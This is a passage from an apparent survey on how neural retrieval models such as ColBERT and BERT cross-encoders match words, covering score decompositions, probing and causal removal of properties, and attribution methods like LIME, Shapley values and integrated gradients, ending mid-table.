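In an article introducing the study, Formal and Clinchant (2020) describe the measure, Δ, as a difference of averages. The larger a word's Δ, the more score a document loses when it lacks that exact word. For words that BERT splits into pieces, the researchers added up the pieces' values. The correlation between Δ and IDF was 0.667. In the query "causes of left ventricular hypertrophy", the values were 0.35 for "causes", 0.11 for "of", 0.64 for "left", 1.14 for "ventricular" and 1.62 for "hypertrophy". A document that replaces "hypertrophy" with another term therefore loses far more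 score than one that lacks "of".

The untrained BERT already showed this pattern, but training on relevance strengthened it considerably for words with an IDF above 8. Some of the correlation may come from how it was measured, because BERT splits rare words into pieces more often and the measure adds up the pieces.

### Why rare words match exactly

Formal and colleagues hypothesized that whether MaxSim matches a query word to the same word in a document depends on how much the word's vector changes with context. If the vector hardly changes, it will be close to the word's vector in any document, and MaxSim will usually pick that word. If it changes a lot, the best match may be any word in the document.

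To test this, they collected all the vectors of one token from the test documents into a matrix and computed its singular values, λ₁, λ₂ and so on. These numbers measure how much of the data lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the main one. They then calculated

λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )

If all the vectors are identical, the ratio is 1. If half of them point in one direction and the other half at right angles to it, the ratio is 0.5, and it falls further as they spread over more directions. The ratio had a correlation of 0.77 with IDF, so the vectors of rare tokens stay close to one direction whatever the context. This analysis treats each piece of a word separately, which avoids the problem of adding up pieces.

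Frequent words, by contrast, can match different words in the document. In the query "when did family feud come out?", about a television show, the best match for "come" was a word from outside the query in 97% of the documents. The matches included "released", "happen", "landing", "july" and "rodgers". Formal and colleagues call these synonyms in a broad sense. "July" fits a question about a release date better than it fits the word "come" alone, so the vector of "come" seems to encode something about the whole question.

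A token that occurs only a few times gets a high ratio almost automatically, because a few vectors cannot spread over many directions. This could explain part of the correlation but probably not all of it, because the effect was much stronger after training on relevance, which doesn't change how often a token occurs. The comparison with the untrained model is imperfect, because that model also lacked the layer that compresses vectors from 768 numbers to 128.

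The researchers intervened on the score by removing a word from the sum. Their evidence linking stable vectors to exact matching is correlational, because they did not alter any vectors to see whether the matches changed. Their later work on rare words, covered in the previous section, found that ColBERT matched important words less reliably if they seldom occurred in the training queries.

Token vectors also group by meaning. *ColBERTv2* (2021), which introduced an improved version of the model, sorted nearly 600 million token vectors from MS MARCO into about 262,000 clusters. One cluster consisted largely of words such as "photos" and "photographs", and another of words related to tornadoes. A later section describes attempts to break ColBERT's vectors down into features.

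### How much of the score comes from exact matches?

In *An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning for Late-interaction Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured how much different document tokens contribute to ColBERT's score, using queries and relevant passages from the MS MARCO training data. Tokens that also occurred in the query supplied 69.1% of the score. Very common words such as "the" supplied 25.7%. The 69.1% figure would probably be lower for other kinds of search, since relevant passages in MS MARCO tend to share words with their queries.

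Wang, Macdonald and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Insights into Dense Multi-Representation Retrieval Models*, took the opposite view of the same sum. Their semantic match proportion is the share of the score that comes from matches between different tokens:

SMP(q, d) = Σᵢ [tᵢ ≠ tⱼ] · maxⱼ(qᵢ · dⱼ) / Σᵢ maxⱼ(qᵢ · dⱼ)

The bracket equals 1 if the query token tᵢ and its best match tⱼ are different tokens and 0 if they are the same. In the heron example, "what" and "eat" match different tokens, so the proportion is (0.45 + 0.66) / 2.05, or 0.54. The researchers averaged the proportion over the top ten passages and left out special tokens such as [CLS].

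One study trained ColBERT-style models on several base networks and tested how well each one reranked BM25's candidates when only one type of match counted. The table gives the results for the TREC 2020 queries, on which BM25 had an nDCG of 0.494.

| Base network | Semantic match proportion | nDCG, all matches | Same token only | Different tokens only | Special tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
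| BERT (ColBERT) | 0.387 | 0.707 | 0.527 | 0.139 | 0.519 |
| MiniLM | 0.363 | 0.685 | 0.487 | 0.074 | 0.523 |
| RoBERTa | 0.607 | 0.695 | 0.397 | 0.261 | 0.635 |
| ALBERT | 0.390 | 0.630 | 0.505 | 0.074 | 0.460 |

A match counts as "semantic" here whenever the two tokens differ, which makes RoBERTa's 0.607 misleading. RoBERTa's vocabulary is case-sensitive. It contains "casualties" as one token but splits "Casualties" into "Cas", "ual" and "ties", so a match between the two spellings counts as semantic even though the word is the same. A match between "enter" and "entered" also counts as semantic, though Wang and colleagues found that word forms with a common stem contributed little, about 0.02 in every model.

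In ColBERT, matches with frequent document tokens (the quarter with the lowest IDF) contributed 0.365 of the total 0.387, while matches with the quarter with the highest IDF contributed only 0.001. This agrees with the white-box study, in which frequent words had the most variable vectors. It also means that much of the semantic matching in ColBERT involves common words whose vectors carry information from their context, and that most of it doesn't look like pairing "car" with "vehicle".

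With exact matches alone, ColBERT ranks passages about as well as BM25. Matches between different tokens may be more useful than their score of 0.139 alone suggests. If the exact matches are simply dropped from the sum, a passage containing "shingles" gets nothing for that query word, while a passage containing only "rash" still gets some credit, so the test favours passages that lack the query's words. Keeping only exact matches also removes the special tokens, so the fall from 0.707 to 0.527 doesn't measure the value of semantic matches alone.

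### Special tokens that reweight the query

Special tokens stand for no word, yet on their own they ranked passages about as well as BM25. ColBERT puts [Q] at the start of each query and pads short queries with [MASK] tokens, usually to a total of 32 tokens. BERT was trained to predict hidden words at [MASK] positions. *ColBERT* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, suggested that the padding might add new terms to the query or change the weight of existing ones, and called it essential for the model's effectiveness. *Introducing Neural Bag of Whole-Words with ColBERTer* (2022) notes that these special tokens make ColBERT less transparent, because it is hard to tell users what each one stands for.

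Giacalone and Zanibbi (2024), in *ColBERT's [MASK]-based Query Augmentation*, found that [MASK] tokens mostly change the weights of terms already in the query. The researchers replaced each [MASK] vector in ColBERTv2 with the nearest vector of another query token, which would have removed any new terms the [MASK] tokens had introduced. But nDCG over the top ten results fell only from 0.749 to 0.745, which was not statistically significant. Over the top 1,000 it fell from 0.712 to 0.703, which was significant, so the replacements lost some information.

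A [MASK] vector close to a query word acts like an extra copy of that word in the sum. If three [MASK] vectors in the heron example were identical to the vector of "herons", the word would count four times, and its share of the score would rise from 46% to 77%. MaxSim gives every query token the same weight, but the network can use the [MASK] tokens to give some words more weight.

Changing the number of [MASK] tokens doesn't alter the vectors of the other tokens, because no other token attends to them. Giacalone and Zanibbi varied the number from 0 to 96. On most measures, ranking quality was slightly worse with four [MASK] tokens than with none, then rose sharply up to about 24, which brings an average query to about 32 tokens, and stayed almost level after that. When they extended queries to 128 tokens, nDCG fell from 0.749 to 0.743. The additional [MASK] vectors repeat the same cycle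 of similarities to the query words, which probably explains why adding many more does so little harm.

However, ColBERT can learn to work without the padding. The simplified model in the white-box study had no padding and ranked almost as well as the original.

The weights also depend on word order. When the researchers reordered queries, for example from "what is love" to "love is what", the vectors of [Q] and [MASK] changed a lot, while those of [CLS], [SEP] and the words changed much less. The researchers suspect that [Q] also adds weight to certain words. [CLS] and [SEP] may have a different role. Giacalone (2024) reports in the thesis *GoalBERT* that they can act as summaries of the text, which would help explain how special tokens can rank passages on their own.

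Long queries leave little or no room for padding. *Reproduction Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that ColBERTv2 and a related model, ConstBERT, performed 86% to 97% worse on long narrative queries than on ordinary web queries. Performance stopped improving after about 20 words. The paper attributes this to MaxSim's equal weighting, which cannot separate informative words from filler, but ColBERT's standard limit of 32 query tokens could produce a similar plateau. To address the equal weighting, *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) adds a 129-parameter component that learns how much weight to give each query token.

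### Which document tokens are needed?

ColBERT stores a vector for every document token, which takes a lot of space, so engineers look for tokens they can delete. Their results are also evidence about how ColBERT matches words, because they show how deleting particular tokens affects its rankings.

Liu and colleagues divided each document into ten equal parts. The first tenth supplied 34.3% of ColBERT's score and the last tenth 2.4%. The researchers suggest this is because writers put important words first, but the model could also give more weight to early positions, and this measurement cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Tokens with a high IDF also contributed disproportionately to the score. The researchers then tried keeping only the first tokens, only those with the highest IDF, or only those most similar to the rest of the document. Some of these methods saved considerable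 space with little loss of ranking quality.

IDF is still an imperfect guide to which tokens ColBERT needs. Kankanampati, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A Voronoi Cell Formulation for Principled Token Pruning in Late-Interaction Retrieval Models*, define a token's importance by the region of possible query vectors for which it is the best match. Deleting the token affects only those queries, and the loss for each is the gap between the best and second-best match:

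Error(dᵢ) = average over queries of ( max over all tokens − max over all tokens except dᵢ )

For the heron query, deleting "herons" from the document would lower the score by 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42, and deleting "hunt" would lower it by only 0.66 − 0.58 = 0.08. Deleting "small" would not change the score, but the word might matter for a query about the size of a heron's prey. The method therefore calculates each token's error as the average drop in score over about 10,000 random query vectors, deletes the token with the smallest error, and recalculates the errors of the rest.

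Kankanampati and colleagues report that this preserves ranking quality better than earlier methods, particularly when it removes as much as 90% of a document's tokens. They also found that the average error is linearly related to nDCG. A token can therefore be removed with little effect, even if the word is rare, because another token in the document has a similar vector. In the German example, deleting "Hauptstadt" would lower that query token's contribution by only 0.055, because the vector of "die" is almost as close.

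### A bias towards long texts

BM25 discounts matches in long documents, but MaxSim doesn't correct for length. How much this matters depends on the encoder. In BERT, every token can attend to every other, so adding text changes all the vectors and can lower the score. Some newer late-interaction models use causal encoders, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in Llama. Adding text to the end of a document then adds new vectors without changing the earlier ones, so each query token's maximum similarity can rise or stay the same but never fall. With a causal encoder, adding any text to the end of "herons hunt small fish", even irrelevant text, would leave the score at 2.05 or raise it.

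Edy, Conti and Macé (2026), in *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics*, looked for this effect in practice. They combined 13 small test collections into one with 56,718 passages and 649 queries, and estimated how much including passages of each length harmed nDCG. With jina-embeddings-v4, a causal late-interaction model, the harm grew almost steadily with length. Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a causal model that produces a single vector, showed no significant length bias. The two models differ in training as well as scoring, so the comparison supports the mathematical argument but doesn't establish that MaxSim is the cause.

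Two late-interaction models with BERT-style attention had a length bias only at the extremes. Unusually long passages did more harm than expected by chance, and unusually short ones did less. This bias may help explain why ColBERT's scores often rose in the *ABNIRML* tests when researchers added a non-relevant sentence to a document. But scores from a cross-encoder and a single-vector retriever often rose too, so MaxSim cannot be the only reason.

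Edy and colleagues also checked whether MaxSim loses useful information by ignoring all but the best match. For 201 queries on which a model had failed to put the relevant passage in its top ten, they compared the ignored matches in relevant and non-relevant passages. They found no consistent difference overall, although relevant passages had more strong matches in one collection of arguments, which had only 15 of these queries.

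### Predicting ColBERT's rankings from keyword features

Researchers can also measure how closely ColBERT resembles keyword search by training a simpler model, called a surrogate, to reproduce its output. Sukherman, Frenk and colleagues (2026), in *NEAT-IR*, gave their surrogates 26 traditional features, including the BM25 score, the share of query words found in the passage and the position of the first match. The data consisted of 9,650 MS MARCO queries, each with five passages scored by ColBERTv2.

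One surrogate predicted the scores and explained about 28% of their variance. Its most influential features were the average IDF of the query's words and the query's length. Both are the same for all five passages, so they affect how high a query's scores are but cannot by themselves determine which passage comes first. A second surrogate, which predicted the order of the passages, relied more on features that compare passage and query, such as the summed IDF of the matching words.

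Sukherman and colleagues report that the second surrogate reached an nDCG of 0.99 and conclude that keyword features preserve ColBERT's rankings almost perfectly. Agreement was much weaker on their other measure, Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of passages. The τ was 0.38, which means that, if there are no ties, the surrogate and ColBERT ordered about 69% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% for random guessing.

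The nDCG is so high partly because there are only five passages, and all of them count towards it. If ColBERT's scores are used as the relevance grades, passages with similar scores produce a high nDCG in any order. For example, scores of 22, 21, 20, 19 and 18 give 0.95 even in reverse order. The paper compares its 0.99 with 0.59 for random ranking, but that baseline assumes one relevant passage and four non-relevant ones.

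A more accurate surrogate could show that keyword features are enough to predict what ColBERT does on this kind of data, but like any behavioural test it would not reveal the mechanism. The unexplained 72% of the variance may reflect matching by meaning or keyword features missing from the list. Sukherman and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and they expect the surrogate to do worse on collections where queries and relevant passages share fewer words. The surrogate's worst failures included some queries that ColBERT answered well by matching paraphrases, and others where ColBERT's own scores were poor.

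## What information do the layers hold, and does the ranking use it?

ColBERT's token scores don't show what the network behind them computes. Researchers often use probes to find out what information a ranker's layers hold, such as how rare each word is. To test whether the ranking depends on that information, they have to remove it and rank the documents again.

### How a probe works

A probing experiment on a ranker goes through these steps:

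1. Freeze the ranker, so that its weights can't change.
2. Run many texts through it and save the vectors from one layer.
3. Label each text or word with the property of interest, such as its IDF.
4. Train a small predictor, the probe, to estimate the labels from the vectors.
5. Test the probe on examples it has not seen, and repeat the procedure for the other layers.
6. Compare the result with a control.

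The control is necessary because a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the ranker. It may always guess the most common label, or, if it is flexible enough, learn the task itself. Researchers therefore train the same probe on random vectors, or on vectors from a network not trained to rank. *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026), which uses probes to identify the source named in a search query, compares them with a control that uses no network, a plain text search for the name. The probes did better on the first layers than on the middle ones, and the paper's explanation is that the name already appears in the query.

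Even a well-controlled probe gives only correlational evidence, because later components may not use the information it detects. Ravichander and colleagues found that probes can also be accurate on properties irrelevant to the model's task.

### Early studies of attention

The first studies of BERT rankers looked mainly at attention. In *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a 24-layer BERT as a cross-encoder and examined its attention on 100 MS MARCO queries. The markers [CLS] and [SEP] received the most attention, and removing them lowered the mean reciprocal rank by 15%. Very common words such as "the" received as much attention as all other words, yet removing them made no difference to the ranking. This was early evidence that attention weights don't reliably show what a ranker uses.

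The researchers also deleted one randomly chosen word from each passage, never a very common one, and scored the passage again. Most scores were close to 0 or 1 and most deletions hardly changed them, but deleting one of a few decisive words could lower a score from 1 to nearly 0. Many of these words occurred in the query or closely paraphrased it. For the query "What is a macchiato coffee drink", the decisive words were "macchiato" and "coffee". An older neural ranker relied more on "visible mark", a phrase about the role of the milk.

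Zhan, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of BERT in Document Ranking*, studied a publicly available 12-layer cross-encoder. Much of its attention went to tokens that occur in most passages, such as full stops, and the distribution of attention did not differ significantly between relevant and irrelevant passages. They also used attribution and probes, and blocked attention between query and passage in individual layers, in one direction or both. They concluded that query tokens collect information from the passage, while the vectors of passage tokens are largely independent of the query.

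This appears to conflict with the earlier study by Qiao and colleagues, which concluded that BERT works by letting query and document interact. When they encoded the two separately and compared the [CLS] vectors, the mean reciprocal rank was only 0.043, against 0.337 for the cross-encoder. If document vectors are independent of the query, a system could compute most of them in advance, as a bi-encoder does.

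The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. A document word can have a large effect on the score because query tokens attend to it, even if its own vector never changes in response to the query. The deletion test measures that effect but does not examine the document vectors. Encoding the query and document separately stops information from passing in either direction, so it can't show which direction matters. The very low score in that test probably also reflects how the researchers trained the model, since later bi-encoders built on similar networks rank well. Lu and colleagues propose another way to reconcile the results, covered in a later section, in which document vectors carry query-specific information in the earlier layers and pass it to the query tokens in later ones.

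### Reading word rarity from BERT

IDF depends on the whole collection, which a transformer never sees at once. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT*, tested whether the network's vectors contain it anyway. They calculated the IDF of each token from 3.2 million MS MARCO documents and trained a linear probe to predict it:

predicted IDF = w · z + b

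Here z is the token's vector in a given layer, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. A linear probe does little computation of its own, so if it succeeds, the vectors must already hold the information in a simple form. The researchers measured success by the correlation between predicted and true IDF within each test query.

The probe's predictions correlated with word rarity at about 0.97 when it used the starting vectors from BERT's embedding matrix. The correlation was only 0.036 for random vectors, so the probe had not simply memorised the answers. But it was also high for Word2Vec (0.783) and GloVe (0.948), two older kinds of word vector that don't come from ranking models. Word rarity is evidently easy to read from many kinds of word vector, so finding it in a ranker reveals little about how the ranker works.

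The researchers then probed all twelve layers of three networks: the original BERT, ColBERT, and a ColBERT trained with a lighter method called prefix-tuning.

| Layer | Original BERT | ColBERT | Prefix-tuned ColBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.965 |
| 6 | 0.927 | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| 12 | 0.802 | 0.823 | 0.895 |

The correlation falls from layer to layer in all three. This makes sense if IDF is stored in the embedding matrix, because each layer mixes information from other words into a token's vector. Training on relevance made the correlation fall less, especially with prefix-tuning.

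Choi and colleagues also compared IDF with the attention that [CLS] pays to each query token in the last layer. In the original BERT, no head had a correlation above 0.078. In ColBERT, two heads had correlations of 0.440 and 0.513, while the correlations for most of the others became more strongly negative, down to −0.590. Training had produced some heads that attend to rare words and others that attend to common ones. But the last layer's [CLS] attention affects only one of the many vectors that MaxSim compares, so it can explain only a small part of ColBERT's score.

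The researchers say that their results do not necessarily mean that a ranker uses IDF. When they trained a model to keep IDF more readable in its upper layers, its ranking didn't improve. Lu and colleagues later found stronger evidence that a ranker uses IDF. They altered a component that tracks IDF in one cross-encoder's embedding matrix, and the scores changed largely as expected.

### Where a cross-encoder holds BM25 information

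Wallat, Beringer and colleagues (2023), in *Probing BERT for Ranking Abilities*, probed every layer of two BERT cross-encoders, one trained to rank passages and one trained to rank whole documents. They compared both with the original BERT and with random vectors. Their probes used 60,000 pairs of queries and passages from MS MARCO and tested for four properties:

- the BM25 score of the pair
- semantic similarity, measured by comparing the average GloVe vectors of query and passage
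- named entities, such as people and places
- coreference, which means recognising that "trump" in a query and "the former president" in a passage are the same person

BM25 scores are numbers, so the researchers sorted them into ten classes and had the probe predict the class. Besides accuracy, they measured how easily a probe could learn each property. Suppose one person has to send another the class of every pair, and both have the ranker's vectors. Without any prediction, each of ten classes costs log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. If a probe trained on the labels already sent can predict the next ones, those cost fewer bits. The measure is

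compression = (bits needed without a probe) / (bits needed with a probe)

If the average code length falls to 1.66 bits, the compression is 2. The researchers retrained the probe as they added more labels, starting with 0.1% of the data. A property that the probe can learn from a few examples therefore gets a higher compression than one that needs thousands, even if the probe ends up equally accurate on both.

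For BM25, accuracy differed only slightly between the original BERT and the two rankers, but compression was clearly higher for the passage ranker. Ranking training therefore seems to have made it easier to extract information that BERT already held. In all three networks, BM25 information increased up to layer 5 or 6, then declined slowly and dropped sharply in layer 12. Because BM25 includes IDF, predicting it requires some information about word rarity, but the result doesn't separate rarity from word matching.

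Probes detected semantic similarity most easily around layer 4. Training BERT to rank made semantic similarity slightly easier to detect and also helped with coreference, but not with entities. The probes may account for some of these results, since they had two layers and their own attention mechanism and could do part of the matching.

Wallat and colleagues used the layer results to train new rankers. They trained a cross-encoder to predict BM25 scores from a middle layer while learning to rank from the last. Predicting BM25 from layer 6 raised nDCG on the TREC 2019 queries from 0.678 to 0.690, while predicting it from layer 12 lowered nDCG to 0.659. On the 2020 queries, the biggest gain came from entity recognition at layer 4, which raised nDCG from 0.674 to 0.705. The entity gain was statistically significant, but the nDCG gains from BM25 were not. A property can therefore be useful for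 ranking even if ordinary ranking training does not make it easier to read from the layers.

### Removing a property

Causal probing tests whether a model uses what a probe can read. Elazar and colleagues introduced it in 2021 under the name amnesic probing. If a linear probe reads a property along a direction w in the vector space, researchers can remove that direction from each vector h:

h′ = h − (w · h) w

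with w scaled to length 1. For a vector (3, 4) and the direction (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). Every vector now has a zero in the second position, so a probe can no longer learn anything from it. The researchers put the altered vectors back into the network, let the remaining layers run as usual and measure how much worse the output is.

But the removal may also damage other information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, show how serious this can be. They removed grammatical relations, such as whether a word is a subject or an object, from BERT's vectors and tested how well the model could still predict words. They then removed the same number of random directions as a control.

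| Method | Removals | Accuracy without grammar | Accuracy after random removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered BERT | 0 | 94.1% | – |
| INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

The original work used INLP, which trains a classifier, removes the directions it relies on and repeats this many times. Removing grammar this way nearly destroyed BERT's ability to predict words, but removing random directions did even more damage, so the drop doesn't show whether BERT uses grammar. Mean projection removes only the directions that separate the average vector of each class from the average of the rest. LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) removes everything a linear predictor could use to identify the class. With these two methods, removing grammar did much more harm than removing random directions, as expected if BERT uses it.

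Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the altered network the correct grammatical labels. If the removal took out only grammar, the labels should restore the network's accuracy. Accuracy rose to about 97% after mean projection and LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP. The 97% is above the original 94.1%, so the labels may also help in ways unrelated to replacing what was lost.

Neither control fully accounts for properties that occur together. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) gives the example that if some verbs are nearly always plural, knowing which verb it is reveals its number. Erasing all information about number would then also erase which verb it is. Search has the same problem because rare words are often names, so removing information about word rarity could also remove some information about entities. Random directions are a poor control for this because they don't target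 related properties.

Removal can also leave information behind or damage other concepts, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that a successful removal shows that a model uses a property, but not how.

### Six properties in TCT-ColBERT

Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand (2024), in *Causal Probing for Dual Encoders*, applied the method to TCT-ColBERT. This 12-layer model is a bi-encoder with one vector per text, named after the ColBERT model used as its teacher in training. The researchers tested BM25 scores, semantic similarity, named entities and coreference, as in the 2023 study but with some changes to the labels. They added term importance, measured by the Robertson–Spärck Jones weight described earlier, and question type (whether a question asks for a person, place, number or something else).

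For the three numerical properties, the researchers removed the single direction in the vectors that varies most closely with the property. For the other three, they used a method that adjusts the removal until a competing classifier can no longer predict the property. This required removing one direction for coreference and four for question type. Removing all the information about entities would have required removing so many directions that the vectors would have been damaged, so they stopped at eight and left some of it in place. As a control, they removed random directions, and the probes still worked almost as well.

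They then removed each property from one layer at a time and measured nDCG on TREC queries.

| Property | Layer where a probe reads it best | Layer where removal hurts ranking most |
|---|---|---|
| Term importance | 7 | 9 |
| BM25 score | 9 | 9 |
| Semantic similarity | 8 | no clear effect |
| Named entities | 4 | harm in many layers |
| Coreference | 4 | no clear effect |
| Question type | 10 | 10 |

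Coreference and semantic similarity are the clearest examples of information that a probe can read but whose removal does not hurt the ranking. For properties that do matter to the ranking, the layer where a probe reads them best can differ from the layer where removing them does the most harm. Term importance is easiest to read in layer 7, but removing it does the most harm in layer 9. Belrose and colleagues found a similar gap in ordinary BERT, where removing part-of-speech information had the most effect in layer 11, but probes read it best in earlier layers.

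Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand infer that the model seems to rely more on matching words than on matching meanings. That would be surprising for a bi-encoder, and the way they built the probes offers another explanation. The query and passage in a bi-encoder meet only after the last layer, so the researchers averaged the query's vector q and the passage's vector p to get one input for the probe. For a linear probe with weights w, this gives

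w · (q + p) / 2 = (w · q) / 2 + (w · p) / 2

The query "heron diet" adds the same amount to this prediction whether the passage is about herons or carburettors. A linear probe of this kind therefore cannot detect a match between the two texts, in words or in meaning. It can only learn which queries and which passages tend to have high scores. The direction removed for "BM25" probably reflects how many rare words a text contains more than it reflects matching. The lack of an effect for semantic similarity is also only weak evidence that the model doesn't use meaning. Question type doesn't have this problem because it is a property of the query alone.

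The removals also removed only linear information. Probes with an extra layer could still detect term importance almost as well as before, and the later layers of TCT-ColBERT might too. If so, the measured losses understate how much the model uses term importance.

Removing entity information hurt ranking here, even though ranking training in the 2023 study did not make entities easier to read from the layers. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that how much easier a property becomes to read is a poor measure of how much a ranker depends on it. The BM25 information also peaked later here, in layer 9 instead of layer 5 or 6. The researchers suggest that a bi-encoder has to keep such information until it compares the query and passage, whereas a cross-encoder can combine the two texts early and doesn't need to keep it as long.

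Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand used a random-direction control to check the probes, but compared the ranking results only with the unaltered model, so their control is less complete than the one Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used. Removing one to eight random directions out of 768 would probably do little harm, so the missing comparison is unlikely to overturn the main results. Without it, though, we can't tell whether some of the removed directions were important to the network for other reasons. The study also did not try to restore the ranking by putting a property back.

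Removing properties from the last layer had little effect on ranking. The researchers suggest that the network has by then transformed or combined the information, and they leave open what the final vectors contain instead. The arithmetic of the dot product may be part of the answer. Removing one direction w from both final vectors changes the score from q · p to

q · p − (q · w)(p · w)

This removes one product from a score that depends on 768 dimensions. If relevance is spread over many directions in the final vectors, losing one will rarely change the ranking. A removal in layer 9 can do more harm because three more layers process the altered vectors.

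## Which words and neurons is a ranking attributed to, and can the attributions be trusted?

Attribution starts from the ranker's score, unlike probing, which starts from the information in a layer. ColBERT's score is already a sum over query tokens, but a cross-encoder outputs a single number, so researchers need a separate method to divide it among words or neurons. They have adapted several from other areas of machine learning.

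### Deleting words and fitting a simple model

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs only the ranker's output. To explain one document's score, it makes many copies of the document with different words deleted and has the ranker score each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score from the words that remain. A word's weight in this model is its attribution. The fit minimises

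Σ π(z) · [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−Δ² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the ranker's score for the altered copy z, g(z) is the linear model's prediction, and Ω(g) is a penalty on complicated explanations. The weight π(z) is larger for copies close to the original. Δ is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows.

The linear model is a local surrogate, so it only has to imitate the ranker near one document. Anand and colleagues describe an attempt to imitate a ranker everywhere with one simple model, which could not reproduce the ranker's behaviour in every region even with far more training data.

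Suppose a document has two important words, a and b. The ranker scores four copies of the document, giving 0 points to the copy with neither word, 2 with a alone, 1 with b alone and 5 with both. The words add more together than separately, which a linear model cannot represent, so the weights it assigns depend on how much each copy counts in the fit. If all four count equally, the best fit assigns weights of 3 to a and 2 to b. If the fit ignores the copy with neither word, which is furthest from the original, the weights are 4 and 3.

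Singh and Anand adapted LIME to search in a system called EXS. *Rank-LIME* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) says EXS can explain why a document is relevant, why one document ranks above another, and how the ranker interpreted the query. EXS converts the ranker's output into relevance classes before fitting the linear model, whereas LIRME, a similar method, fits the model directly to the scores.

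### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In search, the words are the players and the score is the payoff. A word's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score across all possible orders of adding the words.

In the example, a adds 2 if it arrives first. If it arrives after b, it raises the score from 1 to 5 and so adds 4. Its value is the average, 3. The word b adds 1 if it arrives first and 3 if it arrives second, so its value is 2. Together they account for all 5 points. For m words, the value of word i is

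φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i, and the second is what i then adds.

Researchers like Shapley values because no other formula satisfies all of these rules:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the full score and the score with no words.
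- A word that never changes the score gets 0.
- Two words that always add the same amount get equal attributions.
- If a word adds at least as much in one model as in another, whatever the other words are, its attribution in the first model is at least as large.

The number of sets doubles with every word and passes a million at 20 words, so a method called KernelSHAP scores only a sample of them. It fits a linear model, as LIME does, but weights the copies so that the result approximates the Shapley values.

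### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how much the score would change if an input changed slightly. Gradients are fast to compute, but they require access to the model's weights, and the gradient at the actual document can be misleading. When a score has levelled off near 0 or 1, as most did in Qiao and colleagues' cross-encoder, the gradient is near zero even for a word that strongly affects the score.

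Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up gradients along a straight path. The path runs from a baseline x′, an input that should contain no evidence either way, to the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

The formula F = 2a + b + 2ab reproduces all four scores in the two-word example. Along the path, a and b both equal t, which rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for a is 2 + 2t, which averages 3, and the gradient for b is 1 + 2t, which averages 2. These averages match the Shapley values, although the two methods don't agree for every function. The gradients at the end of the path are 4 and 3, which add up to 7, more than the score of 5.

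A black picture is an obvious baseline for an image, but text has no equivalent. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024), in *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, compared several baselines on 1,000 MS MARCO inputs. They measured the average gap between the probabilities that a cross-encoder gave to "relevant" and "non-relevant", which should be 0 for a neutral baseline. The gap was 1 with the original text and stayed at 1 when they replaced the query with padding tokens. Replacing all the token vectors with zeros reduced it to 0.67, and replacing all the tokens with padding reduced it to 0.21. They chose full padding because its gap was the closest to 0.

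### Explaining a score, a pair or a list

An explanation of one document's score may not explain its rank. If all ten candidate documents for the query "heron diet" mention "heron" equally often, the word may raise every score without affecting the order. In early experiments for *Rank-LIME*, Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan could not reliably rebuild a ranking from explanations of its individual documents.

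*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) demonstrated the problem with an invented job-applicant ranker whose rules were known. In one test, every applicant met the minimum requirements, so that feature could not affect the order. Shapley values for the individual scores still marked it as the most important feature. The paper's method, which explains the whole list, gave it a value near zero.

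To calculate Shapley values for a list, researchers need to reduce each ranking to one number. RankingSHAP hides the same features in every document, ranks the documents again and calculates Kendall's τ between the new order and the original. *RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) uses nDCG instead. Human relevance grades are often missing, so it uses the ranker's own scores in their place.

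Suppose three documents have grades of 3, 1 and 0. Swapping the top two gives a τ of 0.33, and so does swapping the bottom two, but the nDCG is 0.80 in the first case and 0.96 in the second. RankSHAP, which uses nDCG, therefore gives more credit to words that affect the top places. RankingSHAP, which uses τ, weights all pairs equally by default, but it can be restricted to explaining the top few results or the position of one document. Because τ needs only an order, RankingSHAP also suits language models that output a sorted list without scores.

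Chowdhury and colleagues argue that RankingSHAP breaks the Shapley rules, while Heuss and colleagues say that it inherits them. Heuss and colleagues seem to be right about the method as they define it, because it reduces each altered ranking to a number and then applies the standard Shapley calculation, which obeys the rules for any such number. Chowdhury and colleagues criticise a different formula, which compares the ranker's order with a surrogate model's. The choice between the methods therefore depends on whether τ or nDCG better reflects what the user wants explained.

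### How well the explanations reproduce text rankings

Chowdhury and colleagues compared four methods on 250 queries from each of two collections. For each query, they kept the seven words with the largest attributions and scored each document by adding up the attributions of whichever of those words it contained. They then sorted the documents by score and calculated τ between this order and the ranker's. The table gives the results for the top ten MS MARCO passages.

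| Ranker | Random | EXS | RankLIME | RankingSHAP | RankSHAP |
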